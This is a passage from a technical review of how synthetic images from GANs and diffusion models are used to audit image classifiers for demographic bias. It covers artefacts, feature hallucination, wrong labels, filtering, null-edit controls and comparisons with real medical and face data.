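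Text-to-image generators have skews of their own. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight text-to-image models with requests for neutral faces. Four produced far too many men, and two produced over 80% women. In six models, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used prompts that gave an occupation, a surname or a place and compared the results with US census figures. One model, Imagen-4 Fast, produced a smaller share of Black people than the census recorded for every prompt where the census share was above 5%.

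Neither comparison shows amplification, because the training data may differ from the population in the same way. But both suggest which faces a pretrained generator saw least often in training. An auditor can request equal numbers of images for every group and still get less variety within some groups. *SynthFaces* (2026), a dataset with balanced labels for age, race and gender, comes with a warning that faces may look worse or more alike if their combination of these traits was rare in the generator's training data.

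A small, representative sample of real data can correct the proportions. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* describes a method from 2020 that trains a generator on a large, skewed dataset but gives more weight to the kinds of images that are more common in a small, unbiased one. The method does not need group labels, but, like reweighting a test set, it cannot make up for images that are missing altogether.

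Separate sources can also supply different parts of one audit. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) took synthetic faces from a generator trained on FFHQ, labelled them by race, gender and age with the FairFace software, and sampled them to match the racial make-up of the US in the 2020 census. Each of these three sources introduced its own errors. Ramineni and colleagues combined sources in a similar way for tabular data.

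Dale and colleagues name two ways synthetic data can carry new knowledge. The first is human judgement, as when raters look at a synthetic face and say whether they see a man or a woman. This works for anything visible in the picture, but no rater can establish whether the imaginary patient in a synthetic chest scan had COVID-19. The second is theory, as when someone who knows that rotating a photograph does not change what it shows creates rotated copies with reliable labels. The same reasoning justifies adding rain to a picture of a road.

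The last facts missing from the hair example are the shares of women with short hair in the new domain, 5% in group A and 40% in group B. An auditor could estimate these shares well enough from photographs of 200 women from each group in that domain, with a margin of error of about 7 points for the 40%. But the auditor could also run the classifier on those photographs and count the errors, without a generator. Synthetic faces are more useful when the shares come from a source without pictures, such as a survey of how women wear their hair.

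## How artefacts and spurious correlations produce false findings

When a generator changes an attribute in a picture, it can also add or remove something the auditor didn't ask for. These unintended changes are called artefacts. Some are easy to see, while others are invisible to people. The tested model can react to any of them, so the auditor can wrongly find bias in a fair model or miss it in an unfair one. A picture without artefacts can still have the wrong label.

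### Edits that change more than one attribute

Balakrishnan and colleagues reported two cases of entanglement in their own matched faces. Their program added earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into women. It also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, possibly because men with long hair in the training photographs tended to have beards.

The beards may have hidden an effect. The two gender classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair, so one might expect more errors on men with longer hair, but hair length made almost no difference for men. If a classifier treats long hair as a sign of a woman and a beard as a sign of a man, adding both at once can leave its answer unchanged. Let $\delta$ be the true effect of longer hair on the error rate, $\gamma$ the effect of a beard, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ the shares of faces with beards before and after the edit. If the two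 effects simply add up, an auditor will measure

$$\delta + \gamma\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Suppose longer hair raises the error rate on men by 4 percentage points and a beard lowers it by 10. If the edit that lengthens hair also raises the share of bearded faces from 20% to 60%, the measured effect is $4 - 10 \times 0.4 = 0$, and the auditor wrongly concludes that hair length does not affect the error rate.

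The standard remedy is to ask people to record the unwanted attribute and then adjust for it statistically. Balakrishnan and colleagues' workers had rated facial hair, so the regression could adjust for the beards, but only imperfectly because it used a single coefficient for hair length in both men and women. Nobody had rated earrings, which the researchers noticed only after collecting the ratings. A classifier that treats earrings as a sign of a woman would do better on the synthetic dark-skinned women than on real ones without earrings, so the earrings could have contributed to the finding that skin colour had a negligible effect. The researchers recommend adding each newly discovered attribute to the ratings, but this cannot correct for attributes that nobody has noticed.

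Make-up caused a similar problem in the study of a smile classifier. In a second paper on that work, *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues wrote that adding heavy make-up often changed the style or colour of the hair, and sometimes added or removed a beard. Removing a beard alone switched 11.8% of "not smiling" decisions to "smiling", while adding heavy make-up switched 12.4%. Some of make-up's apparent effect may therefore have come from the removal of beards.

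Denton and colleagues proposed measuring such side effects with human raters. The raters would see a face before and after an edit to attribute $a$, such as make-up, and say whether another attribute $a'$, such as hair, had changed. The average answer is

$$S_{a'}(d_a) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\text{Perceive}_{a'}\big(G(z),\, G(z+d_a)\big)\right]$$

where $d_a$ is the latent direction for $a$. A value near zero would mean that the edit left $a'$ alone. They left this test to future work and ran a simpler check, generating faces from latent points between pairs of faces that the classifier called "smiling". It also called 98% of the new faces "smiling". This suggests that its answers do not jump about erratically between similar synthetic faces, but it does not show that an edit changes only one thing.

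Diffusion models have the same problem for a partly different reason. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, traced it to guidance, the setting that makes an image follow a request more closely. With $c$ for the full list of requested attributes and $\omega$ for the strength of guidance, the model in effect samples from

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\omega}$$

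The exponent applies to every attribute in the list. If a user changes a slightly smiling woman into a man and raises $\omega$ to make the change clearer, the smile also grows stronger. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. In their experiments, adding a smile could also make a person look older and add glasses. Changing the density of breast tissue in a mammogram added circular skin markers.

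Their remedy gives separate strengths to the attributes that should change and those that should not. They tested it by measuring how much more clearly a classifier could detect each attribute after the edit, on a scale up to 100. When they changed the apparent sex of the patient in chest X-rays, standard guidance raised the score for attributes that should have stayed the same by 10.7 points, while their version raised it by 0.6. Disease was one of those attributes, so with standard guidance a disease classifier could change its output after a "sex" edit without responding to sex. The remedy requires labels for the attributes and a correct list of which ones the edit should affect, so it could not have prevented the earrings, which were unlabelled.

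### Features that a translator invents or erases

Translating a picture into another domain can change the feature that a tested model is supposed to detect. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* by translating one type of brain MRI image, Flair, into another, T1. When the T1 training images contained no tumours, CycleGAN removed tumours from the scans it translated. When all the T1 training images contained tumours, it added tumours to scans of healthy brains.

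The adversarial loss causes this, because it rewards a translator for copying any difference between the two collections. If none of the T1 images has a tumour, a tumour gives a translated image away, and the generator can lower its loss by erasing it. Suppose a share $s$ of the source images and a share $t$ of the target images show a tumour. A generator that matches the target distribution perfectly must produce tumours in a share $t$ of its output, so it has to change the diagnosis in at least

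$$|s - t|$$

of the images. With $s = 50\%$ and $t = 80\%$, at least 30% of all the scans, or 60% of the healthy ones, gain a tumour.

An auditor could mistake changes made by an image translator for bias in the model being tested. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a perfect tumour detector treats men and women alike, and trains a translator to turn women's scans into men's. If 20% of the women's scans and 50% of the men's show tumours, a translator that matched the men's scans perfectly would add tumours to at least 30% of the women's. The detector would correctly report these tumours, but an auditor who kept the original labels would count the reports as errors and conclude that the detector fails on men.

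Cohen and colleagues trained 33 models, using three methods and varying the share of target images with tumours across eleven levels, from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new scans, 53% of which showed tumours, and used a classifier to judge the results. CycleGAN changed the apparent diagnosis most. A conditional GAN trained on matching pairs of scans was more stable, and a network trained only to reduce the difference between pixels, with no discriminator, was the most stable. Even that network made large errors on tumours when its training data contained none.

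The comparison was harder on CycleGAN than on the two paired methods, because half of its source scans always had tumours, whatever the share in the target images, while the paired methods had the same share in both. The classifier used to detect tumours in the outputs was only 80% accurate, so the exact percentages mean little. But the direction of the effect is clear, because the number of apparent tumours in CycleGAN's output rose with the share of target images that had tumours.

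The obvious precaution is to train the translator on two collections with the same share of each diagnosis. This requires reliable diagnoses for both collections and protects only labelled features. Matching pairs of images also help but rarely exist. For scans on which someone has outlined the tumour, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks*, a 2021 review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a loss that penalises the generator for failing to preserve the outlined area. Drawing the outlines takes expert time, and this loss would not penalise the generator for adding a tumour elsewhere in the image.

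### Artefacts that become more closely tied to a diagnosis

A generator can also strengthen a misleading correlation that was already in its training data. Photographs of skin lesions often contain things unrelated to the disease, such as hair, rulers and the dark frame that some instruments leave around the picture. For *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022), Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros trained one conditional GAN on both benign and malignant lesions, and a separate unconditional GAN on each class. A trained annotator then recorded the artefacts in 6,000 real and synthetic images. These are the counts per 1,000 images:

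| Images (2022) | Frame, benign | Frame, malignant | Ruler, benign | Ruler, malignant | No artefact, benign | No artefact, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 57 | 251 | 211 | 287 | 269 | 141 |
| Conditional GAN | 84 | 365 | 186 | 110 | 352 | 328 |
| Separate GANs | 78 | 381 | 94 | 41 | 412 | 289 |

The correlation between frames and malignancy was 28.7% in the real images, 33.7% in those from the conditional GAN and 36.0% in those from the separate GANs. This modest increase comes mostly from frames becoming more common in both classes. The kind of frame changed more than the correlation did. The annotator found only thin or faint frames on synthetic benign lesions, while synthetic malignant lesions had large dark frames or strong shading at the edges.

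Rulers changed in the opposite way, from being more common on malignant lesions in the real images to being more common on benign lesions in the synthetic ones. Rare artefacts, such as dust and written dates, mostly disappeared. Mikołajczyk and colleagues concluded that GANs amplify strong biases and weaken small ones.

A synthetic test set with these faults could hide a serious bias. Suppose a model calls a lesion malignant whenever its image has a large dark frame. None of the synthetic images of benign lesions has such a frame, so the test would not reveal this error. If a real clinic's camera leaves dark frames and most of the clinic's patients are old, the model would wrongly call many older people's benign lesions malignant.

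Mikołajczyk and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence with a test called counterfactual bias insertion. They pasted an artefact onto every picture in a set of 7,530 real images, ran the classifier on the pictures before and after, and counted how many predictions switched between benign and malignant. They used five frames, five rulers and five examples of each of three kinds of hair, and averaged the counts within each kind. They repeated the test on classifiers with different training data:

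| Training data (2022) | F1 score | Switched by a frame | Switched by a ruler | Switched by dense hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.0% | 129 | 81 | 109 |
| Real, plus malignant images from a separate GAN | 91.5% | 59 | 81 | 122 |
| Real, plus malignant images from the conditional GAN | 89.7% | 223 | 79 | 439 |
| Conditional GAN only | 80.4% | 290 | 200 | 325 |
| Separate GANs only | 76.0% | 413 | 154 | 1,089 |

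When the training data came only from the separate GANs, inserting a frame switched an average of 297 predictions from malignant to benign, equal to about 29% of the 1,021 malignant images in the test set. Although frames were a sign of malignancy in the training images, Mikołajczyk and colleagues found that thin frames usually pushed predictions towards benign and large ones towards malignant, which fits the thin frames on the synthetic benign lesions.

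Other results in the table are harder to interpret. The classifiers trained only on synthetic images were also less accurate, and may have switched more often because they classified more of the lesions with low confidence. Adding images from a separate GAN more than halved the switches caused by frames, but this was the best of several approaches the researchers tried. The number of switches with real training data varied widely between the five frames, with a standard deviation of 119.

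The insertion test is a useful remedy because it needs no generator. The photograph is real and the pasted artefact is the only change. However, the test works only for things that someone can cut out and paste, so it cannot make a patient look older. It also counts changed answers without checking which answer was right, and a large pasted frame might cover part of the lesion.

### Traces that people cannot see

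A synthetic face can fool people and still differ from a photograph in ways that a computer detects easily. A GAN usually starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges (upsamples) it in stages, often doubling the width and height each time. The generator fills the gaps between the existing numbers, for example by copying the nearest one, and the repetition leaves a faint regular pattern.

Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, made the pattern visible with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe broad areas of colour, and fast ones describe edges and fine texture. In photographs, the waves get steadily weaker as they get faster. In images from several kinds of GAN, the researchers found a grid of excess strength.

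They then trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish photographs of faces from faces generated by StyleGAN, the predecessor of the generator that Balakrishnan and colleagues used. It was right 75.8% of the time when given pixels and 100% when given wave strengths. People playing an online game with similar pictures reportedly peaked at around 75% accuracy.

This shows that the traces exist, but not that an ordinary gender or disease classifier reacts to them. Balakrishnan and colleagues thought this possible, since small, carefully chosen changes to pixels can alter a classifier's output. The traces should largely cancel out if every picture comes from the same generator, as in Joo and Kärkkäinen's test. They matter more when an auditor compares real photographs of one group with synthetic pictures of another, or an original photograph with its edited version.

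Better upsampling weakens the pattern. Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, each with a different upsampling method. A linear classifier that used the strengths of the waves making up each image identified the synthetic images with 98.2% accuracy when the generator upsampled by copying the nearest pixel, 86.0% when it used a smoothing filter and 84.2% when it used a stronger one. But a small neural network could still separate real from synthetic images perfectly.

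*Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) proposed changing the generator's training instead. As *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, describes it, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{generator}} + \lambda L_{\text{spectral}}$$

where the second term penalises any difference between the wave strengths of real and synthetic images. Frank and colleagues tried a similar penalty without success: it either had no effect or made training collapse. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) reported much better wave statistics with a discriminator that examines them directly, but also found that upsampling does not explain all of the mismatch.

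CycleGAN can leave another kind of trace, because its cycle-consistency loss requires it to recover the original image from the translated one. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. In the map that CycleGAN generated from it, the same area looked plain grey, but the dots reappeared in the right places when CycleGAN turned the map back into a photograph. The generator had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal.

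The signal was so fragile that adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, or saving the map as a JPEG file, ruined the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues compared CycleGAN's training to the search for adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to alter a network's output. The hidden signal is designed to influence the second generator, not the tested model, so it may have no effect in an audit, but this has to be checked.

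The hidden signal also makes reconstruction accuracy a less reliable check than auditors might assume. A translator could erase a tumour from a scan, store it invisibly in the translated image and restore it when translating back. The reconstruction would be nearly perfect even though the translated scan no longer showed the tumour.

Filtering out the finest detail is one way to remove such signals. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) added such a filter to CycleGAN for microscope images of cell nuclei, and the translated images became more useful for training a program to outline the nuclei. An auditor could also save every image, real and synthetic, as a JPEG before the test, but compression does not reliably remove upsampling traces. In an experiment by Frank and colleagues, a network that identified which GAN had made an image fell to 71.9% accuracy when about half the images were compressed,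 and recovered to 94.8% after training on compressed images. Both methods also blur real detail, such as skin texture, which the tested model may need.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses recent generative models to produce counterfactual images. Instead of cleaning the image, it repeats each comparison on a smoothed classifier, which should be less sensitive to tiny changes, and reports how often the decision still flips. If the decision still flips, the cause is more likely to be something visible. However, the smoothed classifier is only a substitute for the original, and an auditor testing a commercial service may not be able to train one that behaves the same way.

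### Wrong labels

When a generator draws a man after a request for a woman, a classifier that answers "man" is right, but the auditor counts an error. Let $e$ be the model's true error rate in a group, and $q$ the share of the group's images that show the opposite of their label. For a task with two possible answers, the auditor records an error in two cases: the label is right and the model is wrong, or the label is wrong and the model is right. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the measured error rate is

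$$m = e(1-q) + (1-e)q = e + q(1-2e)$$

Suppose the model errs on 2% of both groups, and the generator depicts the wrong label in 1% of group A's images and 8% of group B's:

$$m_A = 0.02 \times 0.99 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 3.0\%$$
$$m_B = 0.02 \times 0.92 + 0.98 \times 0.08 \approx 9.7\%$$

A perfectly even model now has a false gap of 6.7 points. Wrong labels can also hide a real gap. If the true error rates are 2% in group A and 8% in group B, but 7% of A's labels and 1% of B's are wrong, the measured error rates are 8.7% and 8.8%.

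An auditor who knows $q$ can work backwards:

$$e = \frac{m-q}{1-2q}$$

This changes how to read McDuff and colleagues' results. Their human judges saw a woman in six of the 50 faces that were meant to be Northeast Asian men, so $q$ was about 12%. SightEngine got the gender wrong on 5.85% of Northeast Asian faces, and none of these errors were on women. If half of the Northeast Asian faces were men, the measured error rate on men was about 11.7%, and wrong labels alone could account for all of it. Correcting for wrong labels lowers IBM's rate only from about 40% to about 37%, so IBM's system probably did misclassify many of these faces.

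The correction depends on an accurate estimate of $q$. With six mismatches in 50 faces, $q$ could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%, so SightEngine's true error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. To measure a $q$ of 8% to within one percentage point, an auditor would need judgements on about 2,800 faces per group. The formula also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the generator's. A face halfway between a typical man's and a typical woman's breaks this assumption, because it is likely both to have the wrong label and to be misclassified by the model.

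Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided most of the problem by having human raters label every image. But if the raters misjudge one group's faces more often than another's, their errors replace the generator's in the formula and can produce the same kind of false gap.

### Filters and human checks

Recent studies discard many of their edited images. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used a diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in real photographs. Five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept those that at least three considered correct. This left only 230 of 720 pairs from the CelebA dataset and 144 of 632 from the LFW dataset.

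Five other people then checked the remaining pairs. They found that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% and 93.8% on average. Some of the measured effects are as small as these error rates. The best classifier in one comparison changed its answer on only 2.5% of the CelebA pairs, or about six. Around 4% of the pairs have faults, so differences this small between classifiers mean little.

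Jung and colleagues also deliberately let one confounder through the filter. The diffusion model tended to remove make-up when it edited a woman to look like a man, so they told the annotators to accept changes in make-up rather than lose every pair in which this happened. Anyone who used these pairs to test a smile classifier like Denton and colleagues' could mistake an effect of make-up for an effect of sex.

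Even clean pairs can fail to reveal a bias. Jung and colleagues trained a classifier for blond hair to make the same prediction before and after the edit. The share of CelebA pairs on which its prediction changed fell from 10.3% to 2.5%. On real photographs, however, its largest gap between the sexes, measured by equalised odds, rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. They attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex but are not changed by the edit.

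Automatic filters are cheaper than annotators but let more mistakes through. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about pictures, used a diffusion model to remove one object from each photograph. It rejected an edit if more than 20% of the pixels had changed, or if less than half of the changed area matched the object. About 36% of the candidates from one dataset and 41% from the other passed all the filters. People checked 141 of the examples and found that the edit and its description were correct in 88%.

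Filtering can also remove the cases an auditor most needs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) had to reject many images of unusual things, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. Some were unclear or of poor quality, but the pattern was consistent with a bias in generators towards the familiar. If the same holds for images of people, a filter will discard more images of rare combinations of attributes, and the remaining images may show the most conventional members of each group. An auditor should report how many images the filter removed from each group.

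*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that test images do not need "clinical plausibility" for auditing, because the aim is to understand the classifier and not the disease. This is reasonable for finding out what makes a classifier change its answer, but measuring how often it fails real patients requires images that resemble theirs and have correct labels.

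### Edits that should change nothing

The most direct way to detect an artefact, in faces as in CT scans, is to run the editing process without making a change and check whether the tested model's answer still changes. The study that removed objects from photographs included such a control, in which the diffusion model was instructed to preserve the image's content. Removing an object changed the models' answers more than reconstruction alone did, so editing artefacts did not explain the whole effect. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* similarly ran the ordinary comparison images through the same image model as the altered ones, so that both would contain its artefacts.

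For a fairness audit, the control has to cover each group separately. Let $c_g$ be the share of answers that change after a real edit in group $g$, and $c_g^0$ the share that change after an edit meant to do nothing. A simple corrected gap is

$$(c_B - c_B^0) - (c_A - c_A^0)$$

Suppose a real edit changes 11% of answers in group B and 5% in group A, while an empty edit changes 9% and 3%. Subtracting the empty edit's changes leaves 2 points in each group, so the apparent gap of 6 points disappears. This correction works only if the artefacts of an empty edit are as large as those of a real one. It would not remove the effect of the beards, which appeared only when the program lengthened the hair.

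*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) turned this idea into a set of three measurements, which later studies have adopted:

| Check | What the researcher does | What a good editor produces |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Sets an attribute to the value it already has, repeatedly | The original image |
| Reversibility | Makes an edit and then undoes it | The original image |
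| Effectiveness | Uses a separate classifier to read the edited attribute | The requested value |

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of the composition check, which tests whether the result of a series of edits depends on the path taken. It also mentions comparing several edits made one after another with the same edits made all at once. If ageing a face and then adding glasses gives a different person from doing both together, at least one of the edits has changed something else.

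The checks work only in combination. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returns the original image gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, although it is useless. CycleGAN's hidden signals show that an editor can also score well on reversibility after making a serious unwanted change. The effectiveness score depends on the classifier used to detect the attribute. If that classifier has learned to recognise women by their make-up, the score will count an edit that only adds make-up as successful.

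Repeating an audit with several generators can expose faults specific to one of them. If three generators each had a 10% chance of producing the same false finding, and their faults were independent, all three would produce it in one audit out of 1,000. If the fault came from shared training data, all three could produce it in one audit out of ten.

Different GANs often share faults. Frank and colleagues found frequency traces in every type of GAN they examined. In Mikołajczyk and colleagues' study, the conditional GAN and the separate GANs all strengthened the link between frames and malignancy and reversed the link between rulers and malignancy. These GANs had the same basic design and learned from the same collection of photographs. A second generator is therefore a much stronger check if it has a different design and different training data.

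## Whether findings on synthetic data hold for real people

A synthetic test set can be free of visible artefacts and still produce results that don't hold for real people, for example because the generator learned too little about one group. Researchers check for this by running the same model on synthetic and real data from the same groups and comparing the results. Few have done this for subgroups, and most of the recent comparisons used diffusion models rather than GANs.

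### What a valid comparison needs

As in the experiments on 3S Testing, a comparison of this kind involves three estimates of how well a model performs on a subgroup $g$. One comes from synthetic data, one from a small real test set like those auditors usually have, and one from a much larger real set, the reference, which stands in for the truth. The synthetic data are worth using if they come closer to the reference than the small test set does:

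$$|m_g^{\text{synth}} - m_g^{\text{ref}}| < |m_g^{\text{small}} - m_g^{\text{ref}}|$$

The generator must not have trained on the people in the reference, or it may agree with the reference because it copied some of the records. This risk is greatest for small groups. According to the review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, generators overfit underrepresented groups more than others, which makes it easier to work out who was in the training data.

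The reference also needs enough people in each subgroup. If a model's true error rate in a subgroup is 10%, an estimate from 400 people will usually be within 3 percentage points of it, but an estimate from 40 people will usually be only within about 9. The number of people matters more than the number of images, because images of the same patient are very similar.

The auditor must use the same decision threshold on real and synthetic data. Most classifiers output a probability, and the threshold turns it into a yes or no. If the auditor labels real scans "ill" above a probability of 0.5 but synthetic scans "ill" above 0.1, the error rates will differ even if the synthetic scans are as realistic as the real ones.

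Ramineni and colleagues, who joined two incomplete tables to test for bias, met the first of these conditions by setting aside 30% of each real dataset before generating any data. CTGAN, the only GAN they tried, performed poorly in their comparison. In their test of the link between race and income in Adult, its error was 0.132, compared with 0.005 for the baseline that treated all columns as unrelated. Some of this error may have come from generating the wrong number of people in each group, which an auditor can correct.

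### Intensive care records

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, made the comparison for 32 subgroups, one for each combination of four age bands, two sexes and four ethnic groups. They used records from the first 24 hours of intensive care for 113,380 patients in the eICU database and 38,129 in MIMIC-III. Their models predicted which patients would die and which would stay more than three days.

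They measured performance by the AUROC, which for deaths is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. In each subgroup, 80% of the real patients served as the reference and 20% as the small test set. The researchers repeated this split five times and generated as many synthetic patients as the reference contained. The table shows the average errors in AUROC, and how often the synthetic estimate was the more accurate one:

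| Database and task | Error, small real test | Error, best generator | Subgroups where the best generator won | Subgroups where two other diffusion models won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, deaths | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% | 48% and 60% |
| eICU, long stays | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% | 44% and 52% |
| MIMIC-III, deaths | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% | 68% and 68% |
| MIMIC-III, long stays | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% | 72% and 56% |

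The best generator was a diffusion model with extra penalties, including one for differences between real and synthetic data. The researchers tuned these penalties separately for each row of the table, which probably makes the model look better than it is. On eICU, the other two diffusion models beat the small test set only about half the time.

Good overall agreement did not guarantee good agreement within subgroups. For deaths in MIMIC-III, the best generator's estimate for all patients was off by 0.006, but its average error for a subgroup was 0.081.

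The main weakness of the study is that the reference patients came from the generator's own training data. An auditor would need all of those patients, not just the small test set, to train this generator, and could then test the model on them directly. The results are more relevant to a hospital that cannot share its records and instead trains a generator on them to give outsiders synthetic patients, a use that Ibrahim and colleagues also had in mind.

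### Chest CT scans

The same five researchers then tested medical images in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, published in July 2026. They again used a diffusion model, this time a version of Stable Diffusion that they had adapted to generate chest CT images from prompts giving the patient's sex, age and COVID-19 status.

They started with 168,694 real images of 1,718 patients, some with COVID-19 and some healthy, and divided the patients into four partitions:

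| Partition | Images | Patients | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 58,499 | 588 | Training the classifiers |
| Validation | 22,397 | 197 | Deciding when to stop training |
| Hold-out | 62,829 | 644 | Training the generator; real test sets |
| Minority hold-out | 24,969 | 289 | More patients from rare groups for the real test sets |

They then pooled the last two partitions and divided the patients again into a large reference set (71,037 images of 746 patients) and a small test set (16,761 images of 187 patients). They trained the same type of classifier five times from different random starting points. They generated five synthetic test sets with the same size and demographic mix as the reference set, and averaged the results over all 25 combinations of classifier and synthetic test set.

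Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With $TP$ and $TN$ for the numbers of ill and healthy cases that the classifier gets right, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for missed cases,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect classifier, about 0 for guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is harder to inflate than accuracy when one diagnosis is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, and a classifier finds five of them and wrongly flags five healthy patients. Its accuracy is 90%, but its MCC is 0.44.

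**Ranking the subgroups.** The researchers ranked subgroups of sex and age by MCC and compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_g d_g^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_g$ is the difference between a subgroup's positions in the two rankings and $n$ is the number of subgroups. The ranking from synthetic data matched the reference ranking exactly ($\rho = 1.00$), while the ranking from the small real test set had a correlation of only 0.61. For recall, the share of ill patients whom the classifier finds, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.68.

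These rankings cover only the seven of ten subgroups that the researchers could evaluate. A random ordering of seven has a 1 in 5,040 chance of matching perfectly, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the 0.61 comes from a single draw of 187 patients, and another draw might have given a higher or lower figure.

The MCC also depends on how common the disease is. A classifier that finds 90% of ill patients and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy ones has an MCC of 0.80 in a group where half the people are ill, and 0.62 where a tenth are. If the synthetic test sets copied the share of ill patients in each subgroup, that alone would have reproduced part of the ranking. But recall does not depend on that share, and the ranking by recall was also perfect.

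**Measuring the size of the errors.** The synthetic data did less well at estimating each subgroup's actual MCC. The researchers separated subgroups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small test set from the rest, and calculated the average error of each method:

| Subgroup's images in the small real test | Error in MCC, synthetic data | Error in MCC, small real test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
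| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

The crossover near 1,500 images is approximate, because the researchers compared two averages on either side of that number and did not find the point where the two errors are equal. They advise recalculating the crossover for every new generator and measure.

The small test set is also a weak baseline, because it has about 90 images per patient, so its 1,500 images come from only about 17 people. Some subgroups, such as women over 80, had fewer than 200 images, or roughly two patients. A synthetic estimate does not have to be very good to be more accurate than a test on two patients. Even the reference set would have only about nine patients in such a subgroup, too few to measure the true value reliably.

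A separate classifier recognised the requested age band in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images, while guessing among the five bands would be right 20% of the time. It recognised the requested sex in about 85%. The age classifier may have been inaccurate on real scans too, but many images in a subgroup such as "women over 80" probably did not look like scans of women over 80.

A perfect ranking is still possible under these conditions. Suppose a share $w$ of each subgroup's synthetic images resemble that subgroup, and the rest resemble the average patient. If the measure simply averages over images, as recall does over those of ill patients, the synthetic estimate is

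$$m_g^{\text{synth}} = w\,m_g + (1-w)\,\bar{m}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the model's performance on the average patient. The gap between any two subgroups shrinks to $w$ times its true size, but their order stays the same. With $w$ at one third, a gap of 12 percentage points would look like 4.

A correlation would not reveal this shrinkage either, although the researchers reported high correlations between synthetic and reference results as evidence that the sizes agreed. The correlation across the two sexes was exactly 1.00, but it was calculated from only two points, which always lie on a straight line.

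The researchers drew the reference from a pool of images, 72% of which came from the hold-out partition used to train the generator. The share is probably lower in rare subgroups, because many of their patients came from the minority partition. The generator may still have memorised some of the patients it was later compared with, and the researchers left tests for memorisation to future work. Anyone able to train this generator would also have had 644 real patients on whom to test the classifier.

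The study tests whether synthetic data can help with groups that have few scans. Because all the partitions come from the same collection of scans, it does not test whether synthetic data can predict how a model would perform in an unseen domain.

**Choosing a threshold.** With the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier's overall MCC was 0.047 lower on synthetic images than on real ones. The difference fell to 0.026 with a threshold of 0.24, which the researchers chose using real validation data and applied to both sets. Choosing the threshold using the synthetic images reduced the difference further, to 0.017, but the researchers advise against this because it would hide part of what is lost by replacing real data.

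### Rankings of face recognition systems

The broadest comparison that includes GANs ranks face recognition systems rather than groups of people. In *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (2021), Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel used StyleGAN2 to build a synthetic test set and concluded that it often gave error rates and system rankings similar to those from a real dataset.

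Five years later, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, tested 24 recognition models on that set, eleven other synthetic sets and seven real ones. They compared the rankings on four measures of error. These are the average values of Spearman's coefficient for some of the synthetic sets:

| Synthetic test set | Type of generator | Agreement with real rankings |
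|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | Diffusion model with 3D face model | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | GAN | 0.87 |
| DCFace | Diffusion model | 0.77 |
| HyperFace | GAN | 0.73 |
| SFace2 | GAN | 0.48 |
| SynMulti-PIE (Colbois and colleagues' set) | GAN | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | Diffusion model | −0.52 |

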